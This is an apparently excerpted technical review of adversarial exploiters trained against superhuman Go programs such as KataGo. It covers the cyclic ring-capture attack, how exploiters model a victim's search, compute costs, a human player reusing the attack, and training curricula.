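The exploiter trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it sets up rings and wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, because a ring needs space. The pass-adversary wins on every size.

For most of a lost game, KataGo's value head predicts a win with more than 99% confidence. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the exploiter captures the ring. In some games it swings back and forth several times first. The exploiter's estimate changes more slowly and is less confident.

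Wu has suggested that the mistake may arise because KataGo's network passes information about liberties from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when it has come back to the start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by comparing almost identical positions. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect which groups can survive or which next moves are best, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. In the main victim's network, the differences were strongest in a few channels of layer 26. The comparison links the error to the ring but doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

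### More search for the victim

The cyclic-adversary also beats KataGo when KataGo searches. It used 600 visits per move in all these tests:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended KataGo | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
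| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The exploiter trained only against the defended program, so its results against the original show that the exploiter doesn't depend on a flaw in the defence. The victim's network predates December 2022, when Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, as FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* describes.

The last two rows differ by only five wins, too few to show that the tenfold increase in visits helped. The fall from 97.3% to 72% is much too large to be due to chance. To finish in reasonable time, the two largest searches ran on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective.

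Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wu wrote on Reddit that programs in serious competitions use millions or tens of millions of visits per move, so a test at ten million visits is close to competition conditions. The criticism that the pass-adversary beats only a weakened KataGo therefore doesn't apply to the cyclic-adversary.

Search can correct the value head's mistake only if enough simulated lines reach the capture. If the ring can be captured one move after KataGo's error, a small search will find the capture. If the capture is eight moves away, the search has to follow a long sequence of moves while the value head predicts an easy win at almost every step.

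After about 220 million training steps, the exploiter attacked large groups that KataGo could usually still save until the last moment, and it almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it won mainly by capturing ring-shaped groups. Near 500 million steps, it began to set up rings that were already lost several moves before the capture, and it won more often against victims that used search.

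Pelrine measured this delay in games that KataGo lost. Against an earlier version of the exploiter, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against the final exploiter, with KataGo using ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Each figure comes from 25 games, and the difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.014$).

The win rates in the table don't directly measure how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The exploiter's search still predicts the victim's moves as if the victim didn't search, so the predictions become less accurate as the victim searches more. KataGo might also create fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

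To avoid these problems, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo larger searches from the same positions:

| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

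More search clearly helped in these positions, which came from games against the earlier version of the exploiter. Five other positions came from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, so they are harder than average. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits, which shows that a larger search alone won't remove the weakness on any realistic hardware.

### What the attack cost

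Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute and 109 times as much as the pass-adversary. A lot of this was unnecessary for beating the defended program with 4,096 visits:

| Training compute (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's compute | Win rate at 4,096 victim visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

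The last 1,017 GPU-days raised this win rate by less than two percentage points. But the victim's search grew to 131,072 visits per move during the final stages of training, so the extra compute probably contributed more to the wins at one million and ten million visits.

These shares depend on an estimate of KataGo's training compute, because volunteers contributed much of it. KataGo's records list 6,730 V100 GPU-days for the earlier part of training. Wang and colleagues scaled this up by the number of training examples to get 15,881 GPU-days for the whole run. They believe later examples took more compute to generate, so the true total is probably higher and the exploiter's share is probably lower than 14%.

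### Players who beat the exploiters

Neither exploiter is good at Go in general. The novice author who beat the cyclic-adversary also beat the pass-adversary, by much larger margins.

Similarly, the pass-adversary found an older, weaker KataGo network much harder to beat than the strongest one. By the end of its training, the adversary won almost every game against the strongest network without search, but only about 22% of games against the network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training.

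Pelrine noticed a possible reason for a similar result with the cyclic attack. When a very early KataGo network is far ahead, it often makes unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save the group under attack. A stronger network makes fewer of them and takes points elsewhere, which gives the exploiter time to finish surrounding the group.

### A human uses the cyclic attack

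Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the exploiter's games, then used it without computer help. He builds a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the program's encircling stones, and makes their capture certain before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout the game for the capture to decide the result.

On KGS, he played JBXKata005, a bot that someone outside the project had built on KataGo. It was the strongest bot on the server at the time, with a rank of 9 dan. He won 14 of 15 games (93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to almost 100%). According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

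Pelrine also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which go on the board before the game starts. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. In other games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 visits, a level at which they almost always beat even top professionals.

The Financial Times reported that Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking. According to Mezha.Media, he told the newspaper that the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

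These games also show that the cyclic attack doesn't depend on Tromp-Taylor scoring. Pelrine played under standard human conditions on KGS, and in several of the published games the program resigned after losing the ring. He had no access to the program's network, so a player who has learned the strategy can use it without a victim model or a memorised sequence of moves. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several top Go programs, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo.

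## How accurately the search must model the victim

The exploiters that beat KataGo predicted its replies from its policy head, even when KataGo searched thousands of lines before each move. Search can change a victim's moves, so these predictions are sometimes wrong.

In the two-move tree, move A always draws, while move B wins if the victim makes a mistake and loses if it doesn't. Suppose the victim's policy head makes the mistake 90% of the time, but the victim's search usually notices the danger, so the searching victim makes it only 10% of the time. B is then worth

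$$2 \times 0.1 - 1 = -0.8.$$

Suppose move A always draws, while move B wins if the victim errs and loses otherwise. B is then worth playing only if the victim errs more than half the time. An exploiter that models the victim by its policy head predicts a 90% error rate, so it values B at +0.8 and plays it. The victim actually errs only 10% of the time, and the exploiter loses nine games in ten. More visits wouldn't help, because they only bring the search's estimate closer to +0.8, which is the value of B under the wrong model.

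### Why a wrong model makes a victim look robust

A third move, C, exploits an error in the victim's value head. C works better against the searching victim, because a victim that plays directly from its policy head never uses its value head.

| Move | Error rate of the policy head | Value in the exploiter's search | Error rate of the searching victim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | none | 0 |
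| B | 90% | +0.8 | 10% | −0.8 |
| C | 40% | −0.2 | 70% | +0.4 |

The exploiter plays B and averages −0.8, although a best response would play C and earn 0.4. A developer who saw only the exploiter's result might wrongly conclude that the victim is hard to exploit.

The exploiter's score comes from games against the real victim, so an inaccurate model of the victim can lower the score but can't raise it above what a best response would earn.

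### Five ways to predict the victim's moves

The cheapest victim model is the policy head, which A-MCTS-S uses. Wang and colleagues describe it as a perfect model of a victim without search, but that is only approximately true. KataGo's network can give slightly different probabilities for the same position when the board is rotated or reflected. KataGo therefore averages over several orientations, both when it plays without search and at the root of its search tree. A-MCTS-S skips this step, and a second variant, A-MCTS-S++, includes it:

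$$\bar\pi(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\big(\pi(g(x))\big).$$

Here $g$ rotates or reflects the position $x$, $\pi$ is the policy head, and $g^{-1}$ maps the resulting move probabilities back to the original orientation. $G$ is a random selection from the eight possible orientations. If the network gives a move a probability of 30% in one orientation and 50% in another, the average over the two is 40%. Averaging takes up to eight times as much computation per prediction.

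A-MCTS-R, where R stands for "recursive", runs a new tree search for the victim at every victim turn in the exploiter's tree. If this inner search uses the same number of visits and the same settings as the victim, it reproduces the victim's move probabilities. It can still predict the wrong move, because the victim's search is partly random.

Full simulation of the victim requires a very large amount of computation. An exploiter using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need roughly 2.5 million visits of simulated victim search per move, 600 times as many as the victim uses for its own move. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move, so full simulation on the same hardware would take at least 25 days for one exploiter move.

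Wang and colleagues also propose an alternative that needs less computation, A-MCTS-VM (for "victim model"), but it isn't among the three variants they tested. It trains a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the real victim plays against the exploiter. In the two-move tree, the copy would begin by predicting the mistake 90% of the time. After enough recorded games in which the searching victim made it only 10% of the time, the prediction would fall towards 10%. Each prediction would then take no more computation than one from the policy head, but would reflect the victim's search.

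The exploiter's search must predict the victim's responses even in positions that rarely come up in the recorded games, which is likely to be difficult. For example, once the exploiter stops playing a move, it collects no new data on how the victim responds to that move.

Copying the victim's network requires access to its weights. An attacker without that access could train a predictor from random weights using only the victim's observed moves. Bui and colleagues (2022) used imitation successfully against victims in continuous control tasks, but needed tens of millions of time steps of data. Wang and colleagues, who cite this work, expect Go to need even more.

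| Victim model | Victim-network evaluations per prediction | Access needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head (A-MCTS-S) | 1 | Run the network | Ignores the victim's search |
| Averaged policy head (A-MCTS-S++) | Up to 8 | Run the network | Ignores the victim's search |
| Full simulated search (A-MCTS-R) | About as many as the victim's visits | Run the network with the victim's search settings | Only the victim's randomness |
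| Fine-tuned copy (A-MCTS-VM) | 1, by the copy | Copy the weights | Positions missing from the recorded games |
| Imitation from random weights | None, since it uses its own network | Watch the victim play | Too few recorded games |

### The pass-adversary against eight visits

The largest measured difference between models of the victim comes from tests of the pass-adversary, which wins when KataGo passes too early. Wang and colleagues trained it only against victims without search, then tested it with 200 visits per move against KataGo with eight.

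The exploiter won 15.3% of its games when it predicted KataGo's moves from the policy head, and 87.8% when it used A-MCTS-R. The exploiter's network and the victim were the same in both tests, so the gap of more than 70 percentage points comes entirely from how the exploiter modelled the victim. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the average scores were about −0.69 and +0.76. The first gives no useful bound on exploitability, but the second shows that KataGo with eight visits is highly exploitable, assuming the exploiter played both colours equally often.

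The advantage of A-MCTS-R disappeared quickly. Against KataGo with 16 visits, the pass-adversary won only 8% of its games even with the full simulation. KataGo may have stopped making the losing passes, but the test doesn't establish this because A-MCTS-R corrects only the predictions inside the search tree. The pass-adversary's value head still estimates results against a victim without search, and its policy head still favors moves that worked against that victim. An adversary trained with A-MCTS-R from the start against KataGo with 16 visits might do better.

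### The cyclic-adversary before and after more training

For the cyclic-adversary, which captures ring-shaped groups, the value of an accurate victim model depended on how long the adversary had trained. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier checkpoint, trained for 498 million steps, against victims with at most 256 visits. It won all its games against the defended KataGo with A-MCTS-R, but fewer with A-MCTS-S++.

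The final version trained for about 47 million more steps, against victims with up to 131,072 visits. A-MCTS-R gave it no advantage against victims with up to 128 visits. But this version already won so many games when it modeled the victim with the policy head that a better model could barely raise its win rate, so the comparison can't show that accuracy had stopped mattering. Beyond 128 visits, A-MCTS-R needed too much compute to test in full.

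The final exploiter did so well with a model that leaves out the victim's search probably in part because its value head was trained on games against victims with large searches. The value head could give a low value to positions where such a victim usually escapes, even if the policy head predicted a mistake.

The final exploiter had also learned to set traps that a victim must search further ahead to detect. If the victim's search misses the trap, the victim makes the same mistake as its policy head, so the policy head is an accurate model of it. In the two-move tree, this would raise the searching victim's error rate from 10% back towards 90%.

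Timbers and colleagues also used the policy head as their victim model in their 2020 Go experiments. They report that the exploiter learned a highly effective exploit however many simulations AlphaZero used, although training took significantly longer with more simulations. The exploiter succeeded there too despite the crude model, probably because AlphaZero's search seldom corrected the end-of-game error.

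### Simulating part of the victim's search

Against victims with very large searches, Wang and colleagues tried a compromise in which A-MCTS-R simulates the victim with far fewer visits than the victim really uses. They began with 50 games between the exploiter, using A-MCTS-S++, and KataGo with a million visits per move, and the exploiter lost nine. Pelrine found that in five of those losses, the exploiter had trapped a ring and had a guaranteed win, but then made a mistake that let the ring escape.

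For each of these five games, the exploiter's search was repeated from the last position where the exploiter was still winning, with different amounts of simulated victim search. The exploiter itself always used 600 visits.

| Simulated victim visits | 1 (policy head) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where the exploiter kept its win | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

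Even ten simulated visits corrected two of the five mistakes. A hundred corrected three, but added about 60,000 visits per exploiter move, or 6% of the number the victim itself uses. If the exploiter had won those three games, its record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 to 44.

That estimate is probably optimistic, since all five positions come from games that the exploiter lost with the old model, which takes less compute. A fair comparison would also count games in which the new model leads to a mistake that the old one avoided. Complete games provide some support. Wang and colleagues played a weaker version of the exploiter, with 128 visits per move, against KataGo with 8,192. The exploiter's win rate tended to rise as they simulated more of the victim's search, but not at every step. Each setting had only 48 games, so a measured win rate near 50% could be off by about 14 percentage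 points in either direction.

These results support using a small simulated search against victims with many visits, as Wang and colleagues recommend. The results also suggest using it during training, where it might help the exploiter find better strategies and make fewer mistakes.

### How much the exploiter should search

An exploiter can also use extra computation to search more instead of modeling the victim better. This helped little in Go. Against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary won most often when it used 128 to 600 visits per move, and larger searches didn't help and may have hurt. Against KataGo with eight visits, the pass-adversary gained nothing from searching more, although a better victim model had raised its win rate by more than 70 percentage points in the same match-up.

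Wang and colleagues suggest that the cyclic strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead, but a wrong victim model could also explain the pattern. With more visits, the search approaches a best response to the model rather than to the real victim. With fewer visits, the exploiter relies more on its policy and value heads, which learned from games against the real victim. In the two-move tree, a well-trained policy head might give B a low prior because B has been losing, but a large search would override that prior and play B. Repeating the test with an accurate victim model would show which explanation is right, but at 4,096 victim visits that would take far too much compute.

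In the games with hidden information, by contrast, Timbers and colleagues report that the number of simulations had a very large effect. One reason is that each simulated line deals the victim a random hand. In the earlier betting example, calling is worse than folding by only 0.2 chips on average, but each call wins or loses 2 chips, with a standard deviation of 1.6. After $n$ simulated calls, the typical error in the estimate is $1.6/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.51 for ten calls and 0.06 for 800. The 0.2-chip difference is therefore too small to detect reliably with ten simulated calls, but 800 are enough.

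The two findings also come from different kinds of experiment. Timbers and colleagues varied the number of simulations when tuning the whole method, including training, where a noisy search gives the policy head poor targets. Wang and colleagues varied it only for the test games, after the exploiter's network had trained on searches of 600 visits. Their Go results therefore don't show how well an exploiter would do if it also trained with a smaller search.

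### Playing against other Go programs

The search can also model a different program from the victim it is playing. Wang and colleagues played the cyclic-adversary against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. Its search still used KataGo's policy head to predict replies, so its opponents' moves repeatedly differed from its predictions.

Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. Both won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman at these settings. The exploiter won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs in ordinary play.

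The exploiter may lose many games to the other programs because they are less vulnerable to the cyclic attack, or because they are just as vulnerable but respond differently on the way to the trap. Pelrine's win against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits favours the second explanation, since he used the same basic strategy but could adapt to Leela Zero's moves. One could test this directly by using each program's own policy head in the exploiter's search and leaving everything else unchanged.

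A better model might not close the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also trained separate exploiters against an older and a newer KataGo network. Each exploiter did better against its training opponent than against the other network, at every victim visit count they tried. Separate programs probably also differ in their weaknesses if two versions of the same program do.

### Learned victim models in Connect Four

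The Go experiments compare one victim model with another. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, tested how much having a victim model helps by comparing exploiters with and without one. They used Connect Four, which was small enough for many repeated training runs.

BRExIt builds on *expert iteration* (ExIt), which trains a network to imitate a tree search and then uses the network to guide later searches, much as AlphaZero does. In ExIt, the priors at the victim's turns come from the exploiter's own policy head. BRExIt replaces them with the victim's real move probabilities. A variant, BRExIt-OMS, instead uses a model of the victim learned by an extra head of the exploiter's network.

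BRExIt uses the victim model only as a prior and doesn't sample the victim's replies from it. At the victim's turns, the search still increasingly favours the strongest reply, as ordinary MCTS does. The two-move tree shows how much this matters. Suppose the model correctly gives the mistake a 90% probability, the search visits move B 50 times, and the exploration constant is 2, as in BRExIt. The search samples the mistake first but soon finds the refutation, and only six of the 50 visits end up going to the mistake. B's average is then

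$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 44 \times (-1)}{50} = -0.76.$$

With equal priors on the two replies, it would be −0.88. The accurate model barely changes the result, and the search plays A. A search that samples replies would play B and average +0.8. If the real victim errs only 10% of the time, however, playing B would lose nine games in ten, which BRExIt avoids by playing A. Hernandez and colleagues chose this design because sampling from an imperfect model can produce brittle strategies. The prior matters more in positions where the search takes longer to find the refutation, because it then affects which of many replies the search examines at all.

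The victims were two checkpoints of an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a mixture that picked one of the two at random for each game. Each version of the exploiter trained ten times against each victim, for 48 hours per run and with 50 visits per move. Because every run had the same time limit, the results already account for the time spent querying a victim model. Hernandez and colleagues then measured how often the exploiter's policy head won without search.

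They report the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a run with one method ends with a higher win rate than a run with another:

| Comparison | Probability that the first does better |
|---|---|
| Real victim policy in search, against no victim model | More than 97% |
| Learned victim model in search, against no victim model | About 90% |
| Real victim policy in search, against learned victim model in search | 77% |
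| No victim model, against a learned model that the search doesn't use | 80% |

These figures measure how consistently one method beat another, not by how much. The last row shows that the benefit came from using the model in search. An exploiter that learned to predict the victim's moves only as an extra training task did worse than one that didn't predict them. This conflicts with Wu's finding that predicting the opponent's next move slightly helped KataGo's training. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the prediction task may explain the difference, since their network predicted the victim's move from the current position instead of the next one.

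Hernandez and colleagues also varied whether the learned model trained on the victim's full move probabilities or only on the moves it played. The full probabilities gave more accurate predictions but no detectable improvement in the win rates of BRExIt-OMS. If they indeed make no difference, an attacker who can only watch the victim play would be at no disadvantage. But each comparison used only six runs per method, after the best and worst results had been discarded, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

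Randomness in a victim's play can also disrupt an exploiter's plans. The PPO checkpoint with more training consistently beat the one with less, but the less trained checkpoint was harder for a plain tree search to beat. To win 80% of its games, the search needed 95 simulated lines per move against the less trained checkpoint and 79 against the other. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the less trained checkpoint's very random play disrupted the small search's short plans.

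Neither checkpoint searches before moving, so these experiments don't test whether a learned model can predict a victim that searches. A-MCTS-VM would have to do this in Go, where there are far more positions to learn from.

### Learned models of hidden information

In games with hidden information, the search must also predict what the victim holds. ISMCTS-BR lists every possible hidden state and calculates its exact probability, which is impractical when there are billions of states. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) introduces Generative Best Response (GenBR), which replaces the list with a neural network.

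During training, the program records what the exploiter can see at each of its turns and the full game state, including hidden information. A *generative network* learns to produce plausible full states from the exploiter's view alone. Before each simulated line, the search draws one state from this network instead of from the exact posterior. Training uses the hidden information, but the exploiter has no access to it during play, so it gains no unfair advantage.

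GenBR also allows for uncertainty about which of several known opponents the exploiter is facing. Let $\sigma$ be the mixture from which the program picks an opponent policy $\pi$ before each game. The search splits the joint probability of the full state $h$ and the opponent into two parts:

$$\Pr(h, \pi \mid s, \sigma) = \Pr(h \mid s, \sigma)\, \Pr(\pi \mid h, \sigma).$$

The generative network approximates the first part, and Bayes' rule gives the second exactly. Suppose a cautious opponent and a bluffer are equally likely at the start. Both always bet with a strong hand, but with a weak hand the cautious one bets a quarter of the time and the bluffer three quarters. If the opponent has bet and the network produces a weak hand, the search picks the bluffer with probability $0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25)$, or 75%. If the network produces a strong hand, the two remain equally likely, because both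 would have bet. The second part is unnecessary when testing a single frozen victim.

Li and colleagues applied the method to Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values each item. They report that search with the generative network produced stronger policies, both during training and in play. Both players can gain from a good deal, so the game isn't zero-sum, and the results don't measure exploitability in the sense used for poker and Go.

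An inaccurate generative network can cause the same kind of error as an inaccurate model of the victim's moves. In the betting example with a single victim, the exploiter should call only if the probability of a strong hand is below 75%, and the true probability after a bet is 80%. A network that produced strong hands 76% of the time would still lead to the right decision, but one that produced them 74% of the time would lead the exploiter to call and lose an extra 0.2 chips per hand. GenBR removes the need to list hidden states, but it still requires access to the victim's move probabilities because it takes the opponents' replies from their actual policies.

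## Starting weights and training curricula

An exploiter's network normally starts from random weights and plays almost at random, so a strong victim beats it nearly every time. The pass-adversary, the exploiter that got KataGo to pass too early, trained on about 92,000 games. If it had won only one game in 100,000, the rate one might suppose for a new network, it would have won about once in its entire training run.

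How much a game's result can teach depends on how predictable the result is. If the exploiter wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, each result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the exploiter wins half its games, 0.81 at a win rate of 75%, 0.08 at 1%, and 0.0015 at one win in 10,000.

A *warm start* makes the games more even by starting the exploiter with weights from an earlier training run. A *curriculum* does so by starting with a weak victim and switching to stronger ones as the exploiter improves. The exploiter keeps its weights when the victim changes, so each stage of a curriculum after the first also begins with a warm start.

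### How hard the first wins are to get

Some strong victims lose even to nearly random play. Wang and colleagues began training the pass-adversary against KataGo's checkpoint 127, which played without search. That network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. An untrained exploiter plays much like this program, and its search can find the winning pass because it scores any simulated line that ends the game by the true result. The pass-adversary therefore probably won games from the start.

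The rule that stops KataGo from passing early removes these easy wins. With the rule in place, the only simple program that ever beat checkpoint 127 was one that mirrored its opponent's moves across the board. This may be why Wang and colleagues chose a much weaker first opponent for the cyclic-adversary, which trained only against victims that used the rule.

The Go exploiters that Timbers and colleagues trained without a curriculum also won about 20% and 40% of their games against AlphaZero agents with 800 simulations. Their chess exploiters beat only an early checkpoint. A random start therefore does not always prevent an exploiter from winning, and it matters most when near-random play cannot reach the victim's weaknesses.

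### Learning from lost games

KataGo's auxiliary targets, such as which player will own each point of the board, give the exploiter something to learn even when it loses. Two lost games have the same result, −1, but their ownership labels differ if the exploiter held a corner in only one of them.

Once the exploiter starts to win, a network that already recognises which groups survive should need fewer wins to learn which positions are worth reaching. Wang and colleagues didn't train an exploiter without these targets, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Timbers and colleagues used exploiters with only policy and value heads, which may have made training from random weights harder.

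### Four kinds of warm start

An exploiter can start from four kinds of trained weights, which differ in what the attacker needs and how much evidence supports them.

| Starting weights | What the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | The victim's weights | No known run |
| An earlier checkpoint of the victim | The checkpoint's weights | One run against KataGo |
| An exploiter of a weaker victim | A weaker victim to train against | The curricula against AlphaZero and KataGo |
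| An exploiter of a previous version | The old exploiter | Further training against retrained KataGo networks |

A weaker victim is one the attacker chooses because it is easier to beat, such as the same agent with less search. A previous version is the agent before its developer patched or retrained it, and it may have been just as strong.

### Starting from the victim's own weights

A copy of the victim wins about half its games against the victim if both search equally, so each result provides close to one bit of information from the first game. The copy can also play Go, which is useful even for an unusual attack, because capturing a ring of stones wins the game only if the exploiter has enough points elsewhere.

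To start an exploiter from the victim's weights, the attacker needs access to them, and the developer of a private agent wouldn't normally release them. The weights also fit only a network of the same shape, so an exploiter that starts from KataGo's weights must use 40 blocks of layers instead of six. Each evaluation then takes about 48 times as much computation.

The effect on the search as a whole is much smaller, because the exploiter already runs the victim's network at the victim's turns. If half the new positions in the search are victim turns, and one evaluation of the small network counts as one unit of compute, a pair of positions takes 48 + 1 = 49 units with the small exploiter network and 48 + 48 = 96 with the large one, so the large network makes the search take about twice as much compute.

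More seriously, the copy may share the victim's blind spots. While the cyclic-adversary sets up its trap, KataGo's value head usually gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning. A copy of that network playing the exploiter's side would make the same error and value its own position at about −0.98. If an ordinary move has a value near 0, the copy's search will choose that move and seldom reach the trap. A randomly initialized network does not start with this bias against the trap.

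Trying a new strategy can also hurt the copy's results more. Suppose a half-learned version of the trap wins 5% of games. Training will reinforce it in an exploiter that otherwise loses every game. But a copy that already wins half its games would see its win rate fall from 50% to 5%, so training will push it back towards ordinary play. The copy may then improve by becoming slightly better at Go than the victim, without finding any specific weakness.

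Wang and colleagues started their exploiter from random weights because their rules for the attack didn't allow access to the victim's weights, and because they expected a random start to encourage a search for weaknesses instead of "simply producing a stronger Go player". Neither they nor Timbers and colleagues report an exploiter that started from its victim's weights, so the arguments for and against doing so remain untested in these games.

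An attacker could obtain some of the victim's knowledge without its weights. In their 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues suggested remedying the failed chess runs by first training the exploiter's network to predict the results of games between the agents, then starting from those weights. They don't report trying this. The method requires only the ability to run the victim, but the network would still begin with little experience of positions that self-play rarely reaches, which is where the victim's weaknesses are likely to be.

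### An earlier checkpoint of KataGo

In the closest experiment, a side run, Wang and colleagues started an exploiter from KataGo's checkpoint 63 and trained it against the strongest network with the passing defence. By that checkpoint, KataGo had generated less than 1% of the data used to train the strongest network. Checkpoint 63 has six blocks, like their other exploiters, while checkpoint 79, the next in their curriculum, has ten.

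This is the exploiter that learned to set up seki positions and beat the defended program but not the original.

This result counts against the worry that a warm start yields only a stronger ordinary player. An exploiter that had become better at Go in general should also have beaten the undefended KataGo, which is about as strong as the defended version. Instead, the exploiter found a weakness that the defence had introduced.

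The run is weaker evidence about starting from the victim's own weights. A six-block network from so early in training presumably loses almost every ordinary game against the strongest KataGo network, so unusual play can hardly lower its win rate, whereas a copy of the victim would start with a win rate near 50%. Checkpoint 63 is also less likely to share all of the final network's errors, since Wang and colleagues found that attacks often failed to transfer between early and late checkpoints.

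The cyclic-adversary started from random weights, trained against the same defended network and found a different weakness, one that the undefended network shares. One run of each kind isn't enough to show that the starting weights determined which weakness each exploiter found. A network that already plays some Go might arrange a seki more easily, but two random starts might also have led to different exploits. Wang and colleagues also don't report the win rate, training length or curriculum of the run from checkpoint 63.

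### Raising AlphaZero's search in seven stages

In Go, Timbers and colleagues used a curriculum that kept the victim's network fixed and changed only its search. The exploiter first trained against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, which is almost the same as playing directly from the policy head. It then carried its weights from each stage to the next as the victim's search increased to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations.

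Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of about 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph as showing that win rate against AlphaZero without search, and a win rate of 65% at 800 simulations.

The difference affects how much credit the curriculum deserves. The runs without a curriculum, which reached 20% and 40%, faced a victim with 800 simulations, so only a result at 800 simulations is comparable:

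| Reading | Win rate at 800 simulations | Gain over 40% | Gain over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbers and colleagues' 90% applies at 800 simulations | about 90% | 50 points | 70 points |
| Wang and colleagues' reading | 65% | 25 points | 45 points |

The paper's text doesn't specify how many simulations were behind the 90% or which of the two AlphaZero agents the exploiter was playing, so it's unclear which gain is right, though the improvement is large either way.

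Starting against a victim that uses little search makes wins easier, and it also makes the victim's policy head a nearly correct model of its play. The model becomes less accurate as the victim searches more, but by the time the victim uses 800 simulations, the exploiter's value and policy heads have already learned how to reach the victim's mistakes.

The victim's moves also take much less compute to generate in the early stages. The seven settings add up to 1,561 simulations, so if every stage had the same number of victim moves, the victim's search over the whole curriculum would use less than twice as much compute as in the last stage alone. The exploiter's search doesn't shrink in this way, so the saving on each complete game is smaller.

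### Stronger checkpoints, then more visits

Wang and colleagues changed both the victim's network and its search during training. They could change the network because KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from its entire training history. The pass-adversary trained against checkpoints 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, all without search. Checkpoint 505 was the main victim. The adversary moved to the next checkpoint once it won more than half its games.

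They started with checkpoint 127 to save computation, since it was the strongest 20-block KataGo network and evaluating it takes about half as much computation as evaluating a 40-block network. They describe it as about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, which is correct by checkpoint count (127 of 505), but by training data it was already 42% of the way through.

For the cyclic-adversary, they began with checkpoint 39, which had seen only about 0.2% of the main victim's training data. The full curriculum had 28 stages, all with the passing defence switched on:

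| Stages | KataGo checkpoint | Blocks in the victim's network | Victim's visits per move | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 39, 49, 63 | 6 | No search | 50% |
| 4–6 | 79, 99, 127 | 10, 15, 20 | No search | 50% |
| 7–11 | 200, 300, 400, 469, 505 | 40 | No search | 50% |
| 12–21 | 505 | 40 | 2, doubling up to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22 | 505 | 40 | 1,600 | 75% |
| 23–28 | 505 | 40 | 4,096, doubling up to 131,072 | 75%, until the final stage |

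A threshold keeps the exploiter from facing a stronger victim until it regularly beats the current one. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they raised it from 50% to 75%. One possible reason is that a stage that doubles the visits keeps the same network and weaknesses, so an exploit that already works needs to become more reliable, whereas a new checkpoint may require a different exploit.

Early in training, the cyclic-adversary often beat checkpoint 39 without search, but its attack worked poorly against later checkpoints. An expert who studied these games found no consistent strategy, only a variety of positions in which the early network miscounted the liberties of its groups. Consistent attacks on large groups appeared later, followed by attacks on rings. The early stages may have taught the adversary general skills, such as judging when it could capture a group, but they didn't teach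 it the attack that eventually beat the strongest network.

A checkpoint that is stronger at Go isn't necessarily harder to exploit. By the end of its training, the pass-adversary won far more often against checkpoint 505 than against the weaker checkpoint 127. A curriculum ordered by playing strength can therefore put a difficult victim before an easy one, and a fixed win-rate threshold would then delay the exploiter's move to the easier victim. Increasing the victim's visits gives a more reliable order, since both of the main KataGo exploiters won less often as their victims searched more.

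For the first 498 million of its 545 million training steps (91%), the cyclic-adversary trained only against victims with at most 256 visits. The remaining steps required a lot of compute. If every stage from 11 to 28 had the same number of victim moves, the final stage alone would account for half of the victim's search.

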